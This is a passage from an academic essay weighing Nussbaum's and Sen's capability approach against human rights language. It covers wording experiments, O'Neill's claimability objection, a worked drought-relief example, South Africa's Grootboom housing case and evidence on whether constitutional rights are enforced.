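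Nussbaum does not need Dutch voters or Japanese farmers to learn a technical term, because she thinks people everywhere already ask what they are able to do and be. But advocates who rely on this ordinary question can't also rely on the technical definition. A farmer who says he is able to send his daughter to school may mean only that nobody forbids it, and may not have considered the school fees or how far she has to walk.

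Ordinary use can also make people forget a word's awkward origins. Chinese customers who complain about a faulty phone now talk of *weiquan*, "defending rights", and presumably few of them are thinking about classical attacks on power and profit. The words for "capability" have not become familiar in this way, because they circulate mostly among scholars and officials. German governments have used *Verwirklichungschancen* in their reports on poverty and wealth, but a German tenant is unlikely to use it in a letter to a landlord. The polls on how often people hear of human rights include no matching question about capabilities. Both vocabularies have therefore spread widely among officials and scholars, but nearly all the evidence of use by other people is for rights.

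### Experiments on wording

None of this shows whether wording changes people's minds. Researchers can test this by describing the same problem in different words to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Most available experiments of this kind concern migrants in rich countries.

In *Framing the Immigrant Movement as about Rights, Family, or Economics*, Bloemraad, Voss and Silva tested arguments for giving immigrants legal status on people in California. The arguments appealed to human or citizenship rights, to keeping families together, or to the economy. The researchers expected groups to react differently, so they looked at each separately. In *How Norm-Based Issue Frames Shape Public Support for Refugee Protection Policy*, Schnyder studied France and Germany, comparing appeals to human rights with appeals to human security, humanitarianism, autonomy and the prevention of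 violence against women. She found some evidence that only certain appeals affected support for protecting refugees.

*The Limits of Rights*, by Voss, Silva and Bloemraad, reports a later experiment in which Californian voters were given descriptions of people in hardship. The descriptions varied in whether they appealed to human rights, civil rights or American values, and in whether the person was a citizen or an undocumented immigrant. The voters agreed that hunger, sexual harassment and poor health care violated the human rights of citizens and undocumented immigrants equally. But they were much less willing to have the government help the immigrants, and none of these appeals closed the gap. Appealing to civil rights produced less support for government action than appealing to American values.

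The voters in that experiment accepted the vocabulary of human rights and applied it correctly by any human rights lawyer's standards, but then declined to act on it. This poses a problem for the view that the main obstacle is getting people to accept a vocabulary, whether of rights or capabilities. The result may also reflect the strong views that people in California already held on immigration.

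### How to compare the two directly

These three experiments do not include capability wording, so they cannot test Nussbaum's claim. A direct test would have to change only the wording of a demand. One group might read that every widow has a right to go on farming her husband's land, and another that every widow should really be able to go on farming it. A third group could read that it would be good if widows kept the land. The researchers would repeat this with other subjects, such as clean water and newspapers that criticise the government, because a wording that helps with one subject may not help with another.

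Researchers would also need to know which participants regard human rights as a Western tool, and should ideally ask them some weeks before the test so that the question does not influence their answers. The test should take place in countries where many people hold that view, such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, and in some where few do. Because people are often suspicious of the speaker, half of each group could be told that the statement came from a foreign diplomat and half that it came from a local official.

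After reading about the widow, people should say in their own words what the statement requires, who has to act on it, and what she may do if her brother-in-law takes the field. Asking only whether they agree would be a poor measure. Interviewers in each language would have to check that "really able to" had not become "skilled enough to" in translation.

Such a study would need about 1,250 people for each wording in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70 to 75 per cent. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) had 35,339 respondents, or about 1,040 per country. If researchers divided a sample of that size among three wordings, they could reliably detect only differences of at least nine or ten points within a country, though they could detect smaller ones by pooling countries.

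If Nussbaum's claim is right, the capability wording should gain the most agreement among people who regard human rights as a Western tool. If it gained equally among everyone, the more likely explanation would be that it is milder and so easier to agree with. And if more people agreed that the widow should be able to farm, but fewer thought that anyone had to give the field back, the capability wording would have gained their agreement because it committed them to less.

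## Whether capability claims tell anyone what they owe

"Everyone should be able to be well nourished" is a goal. If a child goes hungry, her society has missed the goal, but no one has necessarily wronged her. The rains may have failed, and everyone who could have helped may have been busy helping other children. By contrast, an employee whose employer withholds her wages has a claim-right, and she knows who has wronged her and what would put it right.

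Critics of capability language object that nobody can tell from a goal alone who fails a hungry child by doing nothing. Capability theorists can fairly answer that goals are still useful, since a ministry that wants every child to be well nourished will spend its money differently from one that wants to export more grain. But the child's mother may want to know who owes her daughter a meal. She can't learn that from Nussbaum's list, although it includes adequate nourishment, and a declaration of human rights might not help her much more.

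### O'Neill's argument

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has raised this difficulty against human rights in several works, including a 2005 article called *The Dark Side of Human Rights*. Her claimability objection is that there is no right to a good until it is clear which people or bodies have the matching duty. Rettig (2022), in *Defending the “claimability objection” from non-conventional arguments*, sets it out in two steps. With its assumptions made explicit, the argument runs:

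1. A person has a right to a good only if it is clear enough who owes it to her.
2. A human right belongs to every person, whatever institutions exist where she lives.
3. Unless an institution assigns the task, it is not clear who owes food, housing or health care to each person who lacks it.
4. Some people live where no institution has assigned the task.
5. Therefore, there is no human right to food, housing or health care.

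O'Neill thinks hunger is important. Kahn (2020) points out in *Beyond Claim-Rights* that O'Neill wants people to recognise that justice makes serious demands, some of them global, that are not human rights. She also accepts that institutions can create a right to food. In a passage that Sen quotes, she writes that economic and social rights "must be institutionalized: if they are not there is no right".

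The third premise most needs defending, and *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* (Collins, 2016) defends it. Nobody can feed every hungry person, so if people can't have a duty to do the impossible, nobody has a duty to feed them all. Perhaps each of us should feed a few and may choose which. But then a hungry man cannot complain that any particular donor wronged him by helping someone else, and every donor could do her full duty while he starved.

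Torture is different, since a person can refrain from torturing everyone at once. Protecting people from torturers, however, takes police and courts, and Collins grants that a right to protection faces the same problem as a right to food. The problem therefore affects parts of the covenant on civil and political rights too. *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* argues that O'Neill's objection is too narrow. A claimable right needs more than an identified duty-bearer, so the objection naturally applies to abstract rights, not to welfare rights as such. A right to a place at the village primary school, for instance, is easier to claim than a right to take part in government, even though everyone knows that the state owes both.

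Changing the vocabulary does not help with any of this. O'Neill was writing about charters and declarations of rights, but "the capability to be well nourished" leaves open who has to provide the food, just as "a right to food" does. The word "right" may make the omission easier to overlook, because it suggests that someone has already worked out who owes what. A minister can win praise for announcing a right to food before deciding which department will pay for it.

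The obvious candidate for the duty to meet a capability claim is the person's own government, and the covenant on economic and social rights does place its duties on states. Kahn replies that many governments cannot provide everything in the human rights treaties. Collins gives the example of Gaza, where she doubted in 2016 that Hamas could provide health care, because medical equipment had to cross borders that Israel and Egypt helped to control. The covenant requires a poor state only to take steps within its means, so a patient in such a state may have no claim to the treatment itself.

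### What the bystanders owed

Sen accepts that rights go together with duties but denies that the duties have to be precise. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, in 1964. By the account he uses, many neighbours watched from their apartments and did nothing. Newspapers had greatly exaggerated what the neighbours saw, but the example works just as well if treated as imaginary. The murderer broke a perfect duty, which specifies exactly what he must not do. The neighbours broke an imperfect duty, a real duty that leaves open who must act, for whom, or how much. It required them to seriously consider what help they could reasonably give.

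Sen holds that imperfect duties correspond to rights just as perfect ones do. Someone who could help should think about how important the right is, how much difference she could make alone or with others, what others are likely to do, and what else she has reason to care about. She can decide not to act, but she can't dismiss the matter as none of her business. Some countries have put a duty of this sort into law. France can punish people for failing to help victims of certain offences, although lawyers have found it hard to agree on how the law applies.

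The murder suits Sen's argument unusually well. There was one victim, and the neighbours were close by and could easily have telephoned the police. Any neighbour who thought about it reasonably would have called, so it hardly matters that the duty was vague. But reasonable people who think seriously about world hunger will do very different things. A nurse in Lyon who gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity has probably done her duty. Even if all her colleagues do the same, a hungry family in Niger may still get nothing. Sen gives good reason to think that the family's right creates duties for other people, but he does not show that anyone owes the family food.

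### Building the missing institution

O'Neill's view has an awkward consequence where governments are weak. If a state closed the only agency that supplied food to the poor, its citizens would seem to lose their right to food. She could answer that the closure would still be unjust, but many people would say it was unjust because the citizens had a right to the food.

Sen answers, as he does about medical care in a poor country, that people can work on the missing institution by campaigning for a law, monitoring officials or helping to set up the agency that a district lacks. This idea is central to the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's account. In passages that Collins quotes, he argues that individuals and governments have a duty "of the highest priority" to find ways of protecting people's basic interests. He says they should create specific entitlements where these would work, and treat building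 the institutions as an urgent goal where entitlements are insufficient or not yet feasible.

This explains how someone can have a serious claim before any agency exists to meet it, but it leaves open who should build the agency. In a country with a functioning parliament, citizens can reasonably expect parliament to do it. If the state has collapsed, the duty falls on everyone in general, and Gilabert accepts that people have latitude until there is a scheme for dividing the work. The gap O'Neill found in the duty to provide food then reappears in the duty to build institutions.

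Kahn takes the more radical position that human rights are not claim-rights at all. On her account, calling something a human right means that governing bodies should give it priority over most other concerns, and that everyone has a weighty duty to help create and maintain a social order that guarantees it to all. She can therefore keep every right in the Universal Declaration, including those that no existing body could secure alone. She also challenges her opponents to explain why demands that happen to have identifiable duty-bearers should come before equally urgent ones that don't.

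The challenge is fair, but Kahn's solution creates a problem for anyone who prefers rights to capabilities. Feinberg valued rights because they let a person claim something as her due, but on Kahn's account a human right need not give its holder a claim against anyone in particular. Such a right looks rather like one of Nussbaum's capabilities given very high priority. If Kahn is right, critics cannot reject capabilities for not being claim-rights, because human rights need not be claim-rights either.

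### A right to fair consideration

Collins argues that Sen and Gilabert have found a real right but misdescribed it. If everyone owes a hungry woman reasonable consideration, then what she has is a right to reasonable consideration. Collins accepts the consequence that there is no human right to food, housing or medical care. In its place she proposes a human right to "socioeconomic consideration". For each of these goods, every person and every organisation capable of making decisions owes everyone else the following:

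- to form a reasonable belief about what, if anything, they should do to help people get the good;
- to give nobody unfair consideration while forming it;
- to act on the conclusion.

Collins also tries to remove the discretion that Sen leaves. A person should look for an action that she reasonably believes would help, would not be wrong, and would do at least as much good as her other options. If several options tie, or she cannot compare them, she must choose at random. Suppose a woman could either tutor disadvantaged children or pay for children's deworming treatment. Tutoring would leave her no time to write a great novel, and paying for the treatment would leave her no money for the paints she needs for a great painting. If neither option is better, she should in effect roll a die. If the roll selects tutoring, she owes tutoring to the children she would teach.

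Collins has the woman acquire her duty by rolling a die because this gives each child the same chance, which choosing on a whim would not. The roll also determines whom she would wrong by doing nothing, which O'Neill said nobody could know.

Rettig defends O'Neill against this proposal on several grounds. Billions of people lack the time, education or information to compare ways of fighting hunger, so Collins can't sensibly place the duty on everyone. Nobody can see into other people's minds to check whether they have deliberated fairly. And when we say that Jack has a human right to food, we normally mean that other people must help him get food, not just give him a fair place in their deliberations.

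Collins has reasonable answers to the first two points. She doesn't ask for professional research, and thinks that following reliable news and discussing one's views with thoughtful friends would probably be enough. The duty can also give way to other demands, such as keeping one's own family alive. As for checking, a detective who searches a house without good reason violates the owner's right to privacy even if he is never caught. Rettig is right that we can recognise an unjustified search when we find one, while fair and unfair deliberation may lead to the same gift. But this difference matters less when the duty-bearer is an organisation. A food ministry keeps minutes and budgets, so investigators can find out if its officials never discussed a starving district.

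Rettig's remaining point is harder to answer, partly because Collins has already conceded it. Collins has defended a different right from the one in the covenant. Her version lets the hungry child's mother demand that others consider her daughter fairly and act on their conclusions. If they did so and helped other children instead, the mother would have no complaint left under that right, even though her daughter would still be hungry.

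### Working back from the entitlement

In her 2007 article, Nussbaum begins with the idea that everyone in the world is entitled to a decent minimum of the capabilities on her list. She says we can then "work back" to how nations, international organisations, multinational companies, non-governmental organisations and individuals might share the matching duties.

This order has an advantage, because someone who starts from duties may count only what existing institutions do and overlook the people whom no institution serves. But knowing everything people are owed does not tell us how to divide the responsibility for providing it. Two people could agree that every child in a country is entitled to adequate food and disagree about whether the country's taxpayers, its former colonial ruler or the companies that mine its copper should pay. A more detailed list of capabilities wouldn't settle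 that disagreement.

In a 2004 article, Nussbaum assigned the duty to humanity as a whole. Collins objects that humanity can't act on a duty because it has no way of making decisions. It would also be unfair to say that humanity wrongs the hungry if some people have done their share or more and others have done nothing. Suppose two strangers could save a drowning toddler only by working together. The philosopher Bill Wringe uses a case like this to argue that they have a duty as a pair. Collins replies that each should try to get the other to cooperate because the attempt is likely to prompt the other to join in, and together they would save the child. This explains what each should do without supposing that the pair has a duty of its own.

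Nussbaum could drop the idea of humanity's duty and keep the rest of her method, but she would then need a rule for assigning shares. Polly Vizard draws her list of capabilities from human rights treaties and would also take the duties from international human rights law, including duties to cooperate across borders. She thinks Sen's imperfect duties are definite enough for lawmakers to codify. A government that had the means to help but did less than was reasonable could then count as having violated a right.

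Vizard's proposal is the most practical of these replies, since most states have already accepted duties under both covenants. A hungry person in one of those states can name at least one body that owes her something. O'Neill need not object, because she accepts rights that institutions create. But the duties come from the treaties and from whatever makes treaties binding, so people in states that have not ratified them need another argument. The law also covers the duties of states much more fully than those of companies or foreign donors.

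### Food in a drought-hit district

Suppose the rains have failed in a farming district and 30,000 people will not have enough to eat for the next 120 days. A capability theorist would first check that they lack the opportunity to eat and are not, say, observing a religious fast. She would then ask what each person needs. Half a kilogram of grain a day may be enough for most adults but not for a nursing mother, and someone with severe diarrhoea needs treatment as well as food. If the average need is half a kilogram a day, each person needs 60 kilograms and the district needs 1,800 tonnes.

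A briefing by the British research institute ODI (2001) explains that Sen's "entitlement approach" looks at a person's overall command over things, given the relevant rights and obligations. People can therefore starve even when there is plenty of food nearby. The causes in this district include lost wages: traders have grain to sell, but farm labourers have no income because there is no harvest to bring in. Upstream, an irrigated estate has pumped so much water from the river that the wells and vegetable gardens of 6,000 people have dried up. The government has 1,200 tonnes of grain in a regional store, but nobody has ordered its release.

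By this stage the investigators know who lacks food, why, and which actions would help. The government could open the store, the estate could pump less water and pay for food, the traders could give grain away, and a foreign state could send some. Each action would expand the same capability, so the capability alone doesn't determine who must do what. That requires a principle about responsibility, and there are several candidates.

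| Principle | Who must act | What they owe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who cause harm must repair it | The estate | Less pumping, and food for the 6,000 whose wells dried up | Leaves out hunger that the drought alone caused |
| Governments must provide for people under their authority | The national government | Release of the grain, and a request for foreign aid if it runs out | The store holds too little |
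| People who can help at modest cost should do so | Foreign states, traders, perhaps the estate again | Grain or money | Many could help, and it is unclear who should go first |

If the estate feeds the 6,000, it must supply 360 tonnes. The government's 1,200 tonnes then go to the other 24,000 people, who get 50 kilograms each, enough for 100 days. They need another 240 tonnes for the last 20 days, and neither of the first two principles identifies anyone who has to supply it. The third gives many people a reason to help but does not settle how much each should give, so the duty is imperfect.

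O'Neill's objection therefore applies to 240 tonnes out of 1,800. This is still a serious gap, since 24,000 people cannot go without food for nearly three weeks. Replacing "capability to be nourished" with "right to food" wouldn't reduce the gap. The covenant would support the government's duty, but it would not require one foreign state to send 80 tonnes and another 160.

A relief agency could close the gap by persuading three foreign governments to pledge 80 tonnes each. If one then failed to deliver, everyone would know which government had broken its word, but it might still be unclear whom it had wronged. If it had promised the grain only to the agency, the villagers would be in much the same position as the lender in Nowheresville, where a borrower who doesn't repay wrongs only the sovereign. To give the villagers a claim, the governments would have to accept that they owed the grain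 to the villagers themselves.

### How companies acquire duties

The estate's share depended on the principle that those who cause harm should repair it. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, rest on a similar idea. *A capability approach to the sustainable development goals* (Horbachevska, van Zeben and Bernaz, 2024) describes their three parts. States have a legal duty to protect people from human rights abuses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and both should make sure victims can get a remedy. The companies' responsibility is a social expectation and not in itself a legal duty, although a growing number of countries have passed laws requiring companies to check for human rights risks. This responsibility applies to all businesses, including AI developers.

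John Ruggie, who developed the principles for the United Nations, asked less of companies than of states because companies do not normally perform public functions, and giving them the same duties as governments might make it unclear who was responsible for what. He also wanted rules that would work in practice, at a time when many businesses opposed any binding duties. Dividing duties between states and companies partly meets O'Neill's demand for identifiable duty-bearers.

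Under Principle 11, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm in which it is involved. Principle 13 covers harm that a company causes or contributes to, and extends to harm directly linked to its products or operations through its business partners, which the company should also try to prevent. If the estate bought fertiliser from a factory that poisoned a village's water, it should press the factory to stop, even though the estate did not poison the water itself.

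Avoiding harm can therefore require a lot of action. Ruggie later gave the example of a company that finds it needs extensive training and new support systems to stop discriminating. He thought it was a mistake to contrast respecting rights with doing good. But the estate has no responsibility under these principles for a labourer who lost his wages solely because the rains failed, even if it could easily afford to feed him.

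Horbachevska and colleagues argue that companies must actively help affected people and communities gain the capabilities they need. They start from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals and 169 targets that governments adopted in 2015 and expect businesses to help achieve. They read the goals as aims to expand people's capabilities. People can lack capabilities even when nobody is harming them, so on this reading a company that merely avoids harm has not done enough. The argument also draws on Henry Shue, who holds, much as Osmani does of the right to food, that a right carries duties to protect and aid people as well as a duty not to deprive them.

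This reading explains why the labourer needs more than an estate that does him no harm, but it doesn't show that the estate, rather than his government or another company, must provide what he lacks. To make that the estate's duty, Horbachevska and colleagues need a further premise about responsibility. They cite other writers who would base duties on an actor's particular resources, expertise or skills. This principle, that people who can help should do so, has the same drawback here as in the drought, because many companies may be able to help the same person. Francis West, whom they also cite, warns that requiring companies to act on every social problem everywhere would make it harder to hold them to account for the harm they do.

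The case for positive duties is much stronger when a company has taken on a public function. If a private firm is a town's only water supplier, a family it cuts off may have no other source of water. The firm has a duty to keep the water running because of the role it has accepted, and one could describe that duty in terms of either rights or capabilities.

Capabilities are more useful for working out what a company owes once it is clear that it owes something. Nussbaum's point about equal housing grants applies to compensation too. Suppose the estate admits that it dried up the wells and pays every household the same sum to dig a deeper one. A family on hard rock would still have no water, because the sum wouldn't cover the expensive drill it needs. If the estate has to restore people's capability to get water, it owes that family the drill as well.

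## Whether capabilities can be enforced in law

A claim is enforceable if a court or similar body can find a breach and remedy it. Critics say that capabilities give judges little to enforce, and a list of capabilities on its own gives them almost nothing. But many declarations of rights give them no more, and some constitutional rights start to look rather like capabilities when judges have to apply them.

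### What a court needs

A court needs five things before it can help anyone: a norm it has authority to apply, a claimant who may sue, a respondent, a standard for deciding when the respondent has broken the norm, and a remedy. A claim for unpaid wages has all five. The employment contract is the norm, the employee can sue her employer, he is in breach if payday has passed and he has not paid her, and the court can order him to pay.

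A claim to housing is harder to enforce. From the principle "Everyone should be able to live somewhere decent", a judge can tell which people are badly off, but not whom they may sue or whether to order a house, a tent or a new policy. The Universal Declaration's right to housing leaves the same questions open. Lawmakers have since answered many of them for rights, but much more rarely for capabilities.

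| Element | Adequate shelter on Nussbaum's list | Adequate housing in the economic and social covenant | Access to adequate housing in South Africa's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | A moral standard | A treaty that binds the states that joined it | The country's highest law |
| Claimant | Anyone below the threshold, but with no court to go to | Individuals, if their state has accepted a separate complaints protocol | People whose right is at stake, or others acting for them |
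| Respondent | Mainly governments | The state | The state, and anyone who interferes with the right |
| Standard of breach | A threshold that each nation sets | Steps towards the right, to the maximum of available resources | Reasonable measures within available resources |
| Remedy | None | A United Nations committee's recommendations | A court order |

The entries in the last column exist because South Africans wrote them into their constitution, not because of the word "right". A parliament could in principle also pass a law on the capability to be housed that named a ministry, set a standard and let people sue.

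### The people of New Rust

Irene Grootboom lived with her own family and her sister's in a shack of about twenty square metres in Wallacedene, a settlement outside Cape Town without water, sewage or refuse services. Some of her neighbours had been waiting seven years for a subsidised house. In September 1998 they began moving onto private land nearby, which they called New Rust and which the authorities had earmarked for low-cost housing. According to New Frame's *Irene Grootboom's unbuilt house* (2020), the group included 390 adults and 510 children. The owner obtained an eviction order. On 18 May 1999, a day early and at the start of the Cape winter, the evictors bulldozed the shacks at the municipality's expense and burned what was inside. Other families had taken the group's old sites in Wallacedene, so they camped on its sports field under plastic sheeting.

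Irene Grootboom and others sued every level of government responsible for housing. Yacoob (2000) wrote the Constitutional Court's unanimous judgment in *Government of the Republic of South Africa versus Irene Grootboom and Others*. Section 26 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise that right progressively.

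A lower court had accepted one of the claimants' two arguments for immediate shelter, which was based on a separate constitutional right of children to shelter. It had ordered the state to house the children with their parents, and thought tents, portable latrines and a supply of water would be the bare minimum. The Constitutional Court set this order aside. The order would have given parents an enforceable right to housing but not disabled or elderly people without young children, and Yacoob worried that children might become "stepping stones to housing for their parents".

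The South African Human Rights Commission and a university law centre, which joined the case to assist the Court, made the other argument. They relied on the United Nations committee that monitors the economic and social covenant. The committee holds that each right has a "minimum core", a basic level that a state must give priority to providing, and that a state where many people lack basic shelter is on the face of it in breach. The judges replied that some people need land, some land and a house, and others a loan, and that they lacked the information to say what the minimum was. They left open whether a court should ever define one.

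The judges asked instead whether the state's housing programme was reasonable. Under this test, they do not consider whether the government could have found a better policy or spent its money more wisely. But a programme must assign tasks to each level of government, have enough money and staff, and work in practice as well as on paper. It may not leave out a significant part of society. Even a programme that houses more people every year may fail the test if it does nothing for those in the most desperate need.

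South Africa's programme did well on most of these counts, and the Court called it a major achievement. But it offered only permanent houses. The Western Cape was building about 22,000 a year while demand grew by 20,000, so the backlog could shrink by only 2,000 a year. Greater Cape Town alone needed about 206,000 homes, which would take 103 years at that rate. In the meantime, the programme provided nothing for people who had lost their shacks in a flood or an eviction, and the Court held that this omission put the state in breach.

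The Court issued a declaratory order requiring the state to devise and carry out a programme that included relief for people with no land, no roof, or intolerable living conditions. It set no deadline or budget and said that nobody could claim shelter "immediately upon demand". The Court left the Human Rights Commission to monitor what the government did.

Yacoob did not use the language of capabilities, but much of his reasoning would suit Sen. He observed that what the state must do to give people access to housing differs between town and country and even from person to person, which is the kind of variation Sen's conversion factors describe. Nussbaum's theory would have required more, because she wants governments to bring every citizen up to a threshold. The Court accepted that many people would live below any decent threshold for years, provided that the plan was reasonable. Her threshold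 is closer to the minimum core, and a judge who adopted it would have had to decide how much shelter is enough.

Courts can sometimes enforce capabilities. Nussbaum (2015), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, describes how India's Supreme Court, beginning in 2001, ordered schools across the country to serve a midday meal with set amounts of calories and protein. Tamil Nadu had pioneered the meals and Kerala had adopted them, so the judges knew that a state could provide them. The South African judges also had a model, because Cape Town had drafted an emergency land programme in June 1999. Their order mentioned the programme as an example of reasonable relief, but did not entitle each claimant to demand it.

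### What the claimants got

Grootboom and her neighbours got their most immediate help through an agreement. On the day of the hearing, in May 2000, the government offered them places on the sports field with waterproofed shelters, basic sanitation and water, saying it acted out of humanity and pragmatism and not because the constitution required it. When the government failed to deliver, the residents went back to the Court in September and obtained an order for basic services. Langford and Kahanovitz (2010) report in *Just Tick the Boxes* that the materials and facilities did arrive, but that residents complained about the water and toilets and their conditions improved little.

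The judgment had more effect on national policy. Two and a half years later ministers approved an emergency housing programme, which became part of the National Housing Code in 2004. The Treasury set aside about 0.8 per cent of the annual housing budget for it. But only municipalities could apply for the money, so a family in a flooded shack still depended on local officials to act.

In Wallacedene the municipality used the judgment against the people who had won it. Geoff Budlender, a lawyer who represented them afterwards, told New Frame that officials said the municipality now had to serve those most in need, and that people with building materials and a serviced site no longer qualified. He found this "deeply ironic" but conceded there was some truth in it. The claimants went onto a waiting list. The journalist Nicholson reported that the province handed over nearly 300 homes in the area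 in July 2008, and that a spokesman said Grootboom was bound to benefit in the next round if she applied. She died a few weeks later in the shack she had built on the temporary site. Another claimant, Mawethu Sila, says that he and most of the others had state houses by 2011.

Mail & Guardian's *Grootboom dies homeless and penniless* (2008) helped to make Grootboom's death a symbol of what constitutional rights fail to deliver. Tim Fish Hodgson, a legal adviser at the International Commission of Jurists, objects in Mail & Guardian's *Communities often 'win in court but fail in reality'* (2017) that she never asked the court for a permanent house, only for emergency shelter and basic services, which she got. The court papers support him, since the claimants applied for temporary shelter until they could obtain permanent accommodation. Still, eight years is a long time to spend in temporary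 shelter, and the Court's declaration set no deadline that she could have accused the state of missing.

A court deadline does not guarantee results either. Residents of the Harry Gwala settlement, east of Johannesburg, had been offered one toilet for every ten families and asked the Constitutional Court for one per household. The Court gave the provincial government 14 months to take a final decision on upgrading the settlement, but five years later the government still had not decided. Winchester (2023), in *Thubakgale*, follows another long dispute, in which residents had a court order for houses. When the municipality missed the deadline, they asked for damages, which the Constitutional Court refused in 2021.

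South African courts have had more success in preventing harm than in making the state provide housing or services. Langford and Kahanovitz count ten Constitutional Court cases on urban evictions and disconnections, of which residents won eight. Only three cases were about getting the state to provide housing or services, and only Grootboom's largely succeeded. A judge can stop an eviction with a single order, but building houses takes land, money and years of work by officials who may be unwilling. The two kinds of case overlap. In 2024 Mathopo, another Constitutional Court judge, was still dealing with how Cape Town provides emergency housing, this time for people facing eviction from districts that were becoming too expensive for them.

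### Reading a right as a capability

Nussbaum thinks judges should ask directly what people are able to do. In *Constitutions and Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2007) argues that a key task of a constitution is to secure the capabilities that a dignified life requires. A judge who interprets a right should therefore look for whatever prevents a group of people from actually using it. This takes history and imagination as well as legal texts, because no judge has lived the life of every group that comes to court. Nussbaum contrasts this approach with "lofty formalism", in which judges are so removed from the facts that they no longer notice these obstacles.

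Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) illustrates the approach. New York had been stopping people's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The United States Supreme Court required a hearing first, and held that letting recipients object in writing was not enough because many did not have the education to write effectively. The judges applied the ordinary right to due process, and decided what it required by considering what the recipients could actually do.

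In one of the 2007 decisions that Nussbaum criticises, the Supreme Court ruled against Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre factory in Alabama. She had discovered late in her career that the company paid her less than men in the same job. Federal law gave her 180 days to complain, and the Court, by five votes to four, counted them from each decision about her pay, so she was years too late. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that employees seldom know what their colleagues earn, and that a small difference may not look like discrimination until it has grown. If the deadline can pass before a woman can learn that she has a complaint, she has a legal right to equal pay but not the capability to use it. Congress changed the rule in 2009.

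The majority could answer that changing a deadline is up to Congress. Nussbaum acknowledges that people disagree about how far judges should go, and her method does not settle this, since a judge may see an obstacle clearly and still think someone else should remove it.

Nussbaum's proposal is also modest in what it asks of judges. Each nation chooses which entitlements to put in its constitution, and judges interpret "the list validated by their own nation", together with its precedents, rather than her list of ten capabilities. Her theory mainly affects what counts as a breach, and it gives judges some guidance on this. She thinks that votes and religious liberty must be equal, while housing need only be adequate. The test in each case is whether an inequality makes some citizens inferior to others in public life.

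Nussbaum has become less willing to let nations set every threshold for themselves. She used to argue that Germany's history justified its ban on anti-Semitic speech, although a similar ban in the United States would be wrong. Then campaigners in India tried to suppress Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus*, and Nussbaum concluded that people would abuse any exception based on local history. She now defends much the same high threshold of protection for speech, religion and association in every country. This gives judges a clearer standard but removes some of the flexibility that was meant to make her list acceptable across cultures.

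In *Human Capabilities and Human Authorities* (2003), the legal scholar Robin West agrees that governments ought to protect capabilities, but finds nothing in Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* to show that they "legally must". Nussbaum's later article partly answers this objection, for countries whose law already contains suitable rights. The objection still stands where the law lacks them. For example, the United States Supreme Court refused in 1973 to recognise education as a fundamental right under the federal constitution, and a judge who thinks that decision correct cannot overrule it just because education is on Nussbaum's list.

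When judges cite capability theorists by name, the citation may have little legal effect. In Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India (2017), nine judges of India's Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. They had to answer the argument that privacy is an elite concern in a country where many people lack basic necessities. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's leading opinion cited Sen's comparison of how democracies and authoritarian governments respond to famine to show that poor people need political freedom too. The comparison was a good answer to an argument about priorities, but the judges based the right on the constitution's protection of life and personal liberty. Sen's comparison gave them no test for deciding when a government had violated that right.

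### Measuring capabilities under a British statute

The Equality Act 2006 requires Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission to monitor changes in society, measure progress towards equality and report to Parliament, and the Commission chose to do this by measuring capabilities. In a 2011 article, Burchardt and Vizard described how they revised their treaty-based list of capabilities for the Commission's monitoring framework after consulting the public and groups at particular risk of disadvantage. The revised list covered ten areas of life, including health, education, physical security and standing before the law. In each area, the framework was designed to record what people achieve, how others treat them, and how much choice and control they have, and to compare the results by sex, ethnicity, disability and other characteristics.

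Suppose the figures for one county show that disabled people are much less able to see a doctor since the local buses stopped running. The Commission must report what it finds, and a minister must put the report before Parliament. But nobody has to bring back the buses, and a disabled resident cannot sue the county because its score is low.

The Commission can investigate an organisation that it suspects of unlawful discrimination and serve a notice requiring it to stop. But these powers enforce equality law, not the framework, so the Commission would need to show that somebody had broken the law. The resident could still use the capability data as evidence in a claim about a different legal duty. Public authorities must consider equality when they make decisions, and if the council withdrew its support for the buses without thinking about disabled passengers, a court could set the decision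 aside.

In 2017 the Commission combined the framework with its other measurement frameworks and reduced the ten areas to six: education, work, living standards, health, justice and personal security, and participation. It used these six in its 2023 report on Britain.

### Whether legal rights change what governments do

North Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and the right to vote. Nussbaum calls it a "showpiece", and a citizen who relied on it would be in serious danger. Rights have much less of an advantage over capabilities in court if many constitutional rights are ones that citizens cannot safely rely on.

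In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg collected data on the constitutions of 194 countries over several decades and examined whether governments respected a right more after promising it. They also ran survey experiments on whether people object more strongly to a policy when they learn it is unconstitutional, and conducted case studies of countries including Colombia, Poland, Russia and Tunisia.

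Chilton and Versteeg found that governments tended to behave better where the constitution protected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming trade unions and political parties or practising a religion. They found no such improvement for most rights that people hold as individuals, including free speech, freedom from torture, education and health care. Their explanation is that organisations can defend the rights they depend on. A union has members, money and a strong interest in its own survival, so it can organise protests and lawsuits when a government attacks it. Patients who cannot get treatment are scattered, often poor, and may never meet one another.

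In an earlier article, from 2017, Chilton and Versteeg found that countries did not measurably increase their spending on education and health care after adding these rights to their constitutions. This challenges the view that rights have already solved the problem of enforcement. But averages across countries can miss real effects. South Africa's emergency housing programme resulted directly from a constitutional right, yet it would barely show up in a comparison of national budgets. It is also hard to separate the effect of a new right from the effect of whatever led the country to adopt it.

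South African experience partly supports their explanation. Langford and Kahanovitz conclude that pressure from the claimants or from civil society best explains which judgments governments carry out, and note that well-organised communities seem to have achieved more than Grootboom's divided community. They also give counterexamples. Prison officials resisted some of the strongest court orders in the country, in a case about prisoners' access to HIV treatment, even though a powerful national movement backed the case. And in Costa Rica and Colombia, courts appear to get fairly good compliance without any movement when they quickly order one specific thing for one person, such as a medicine. Such an order leaves officials much less room for delay than a declaration about a national programme.

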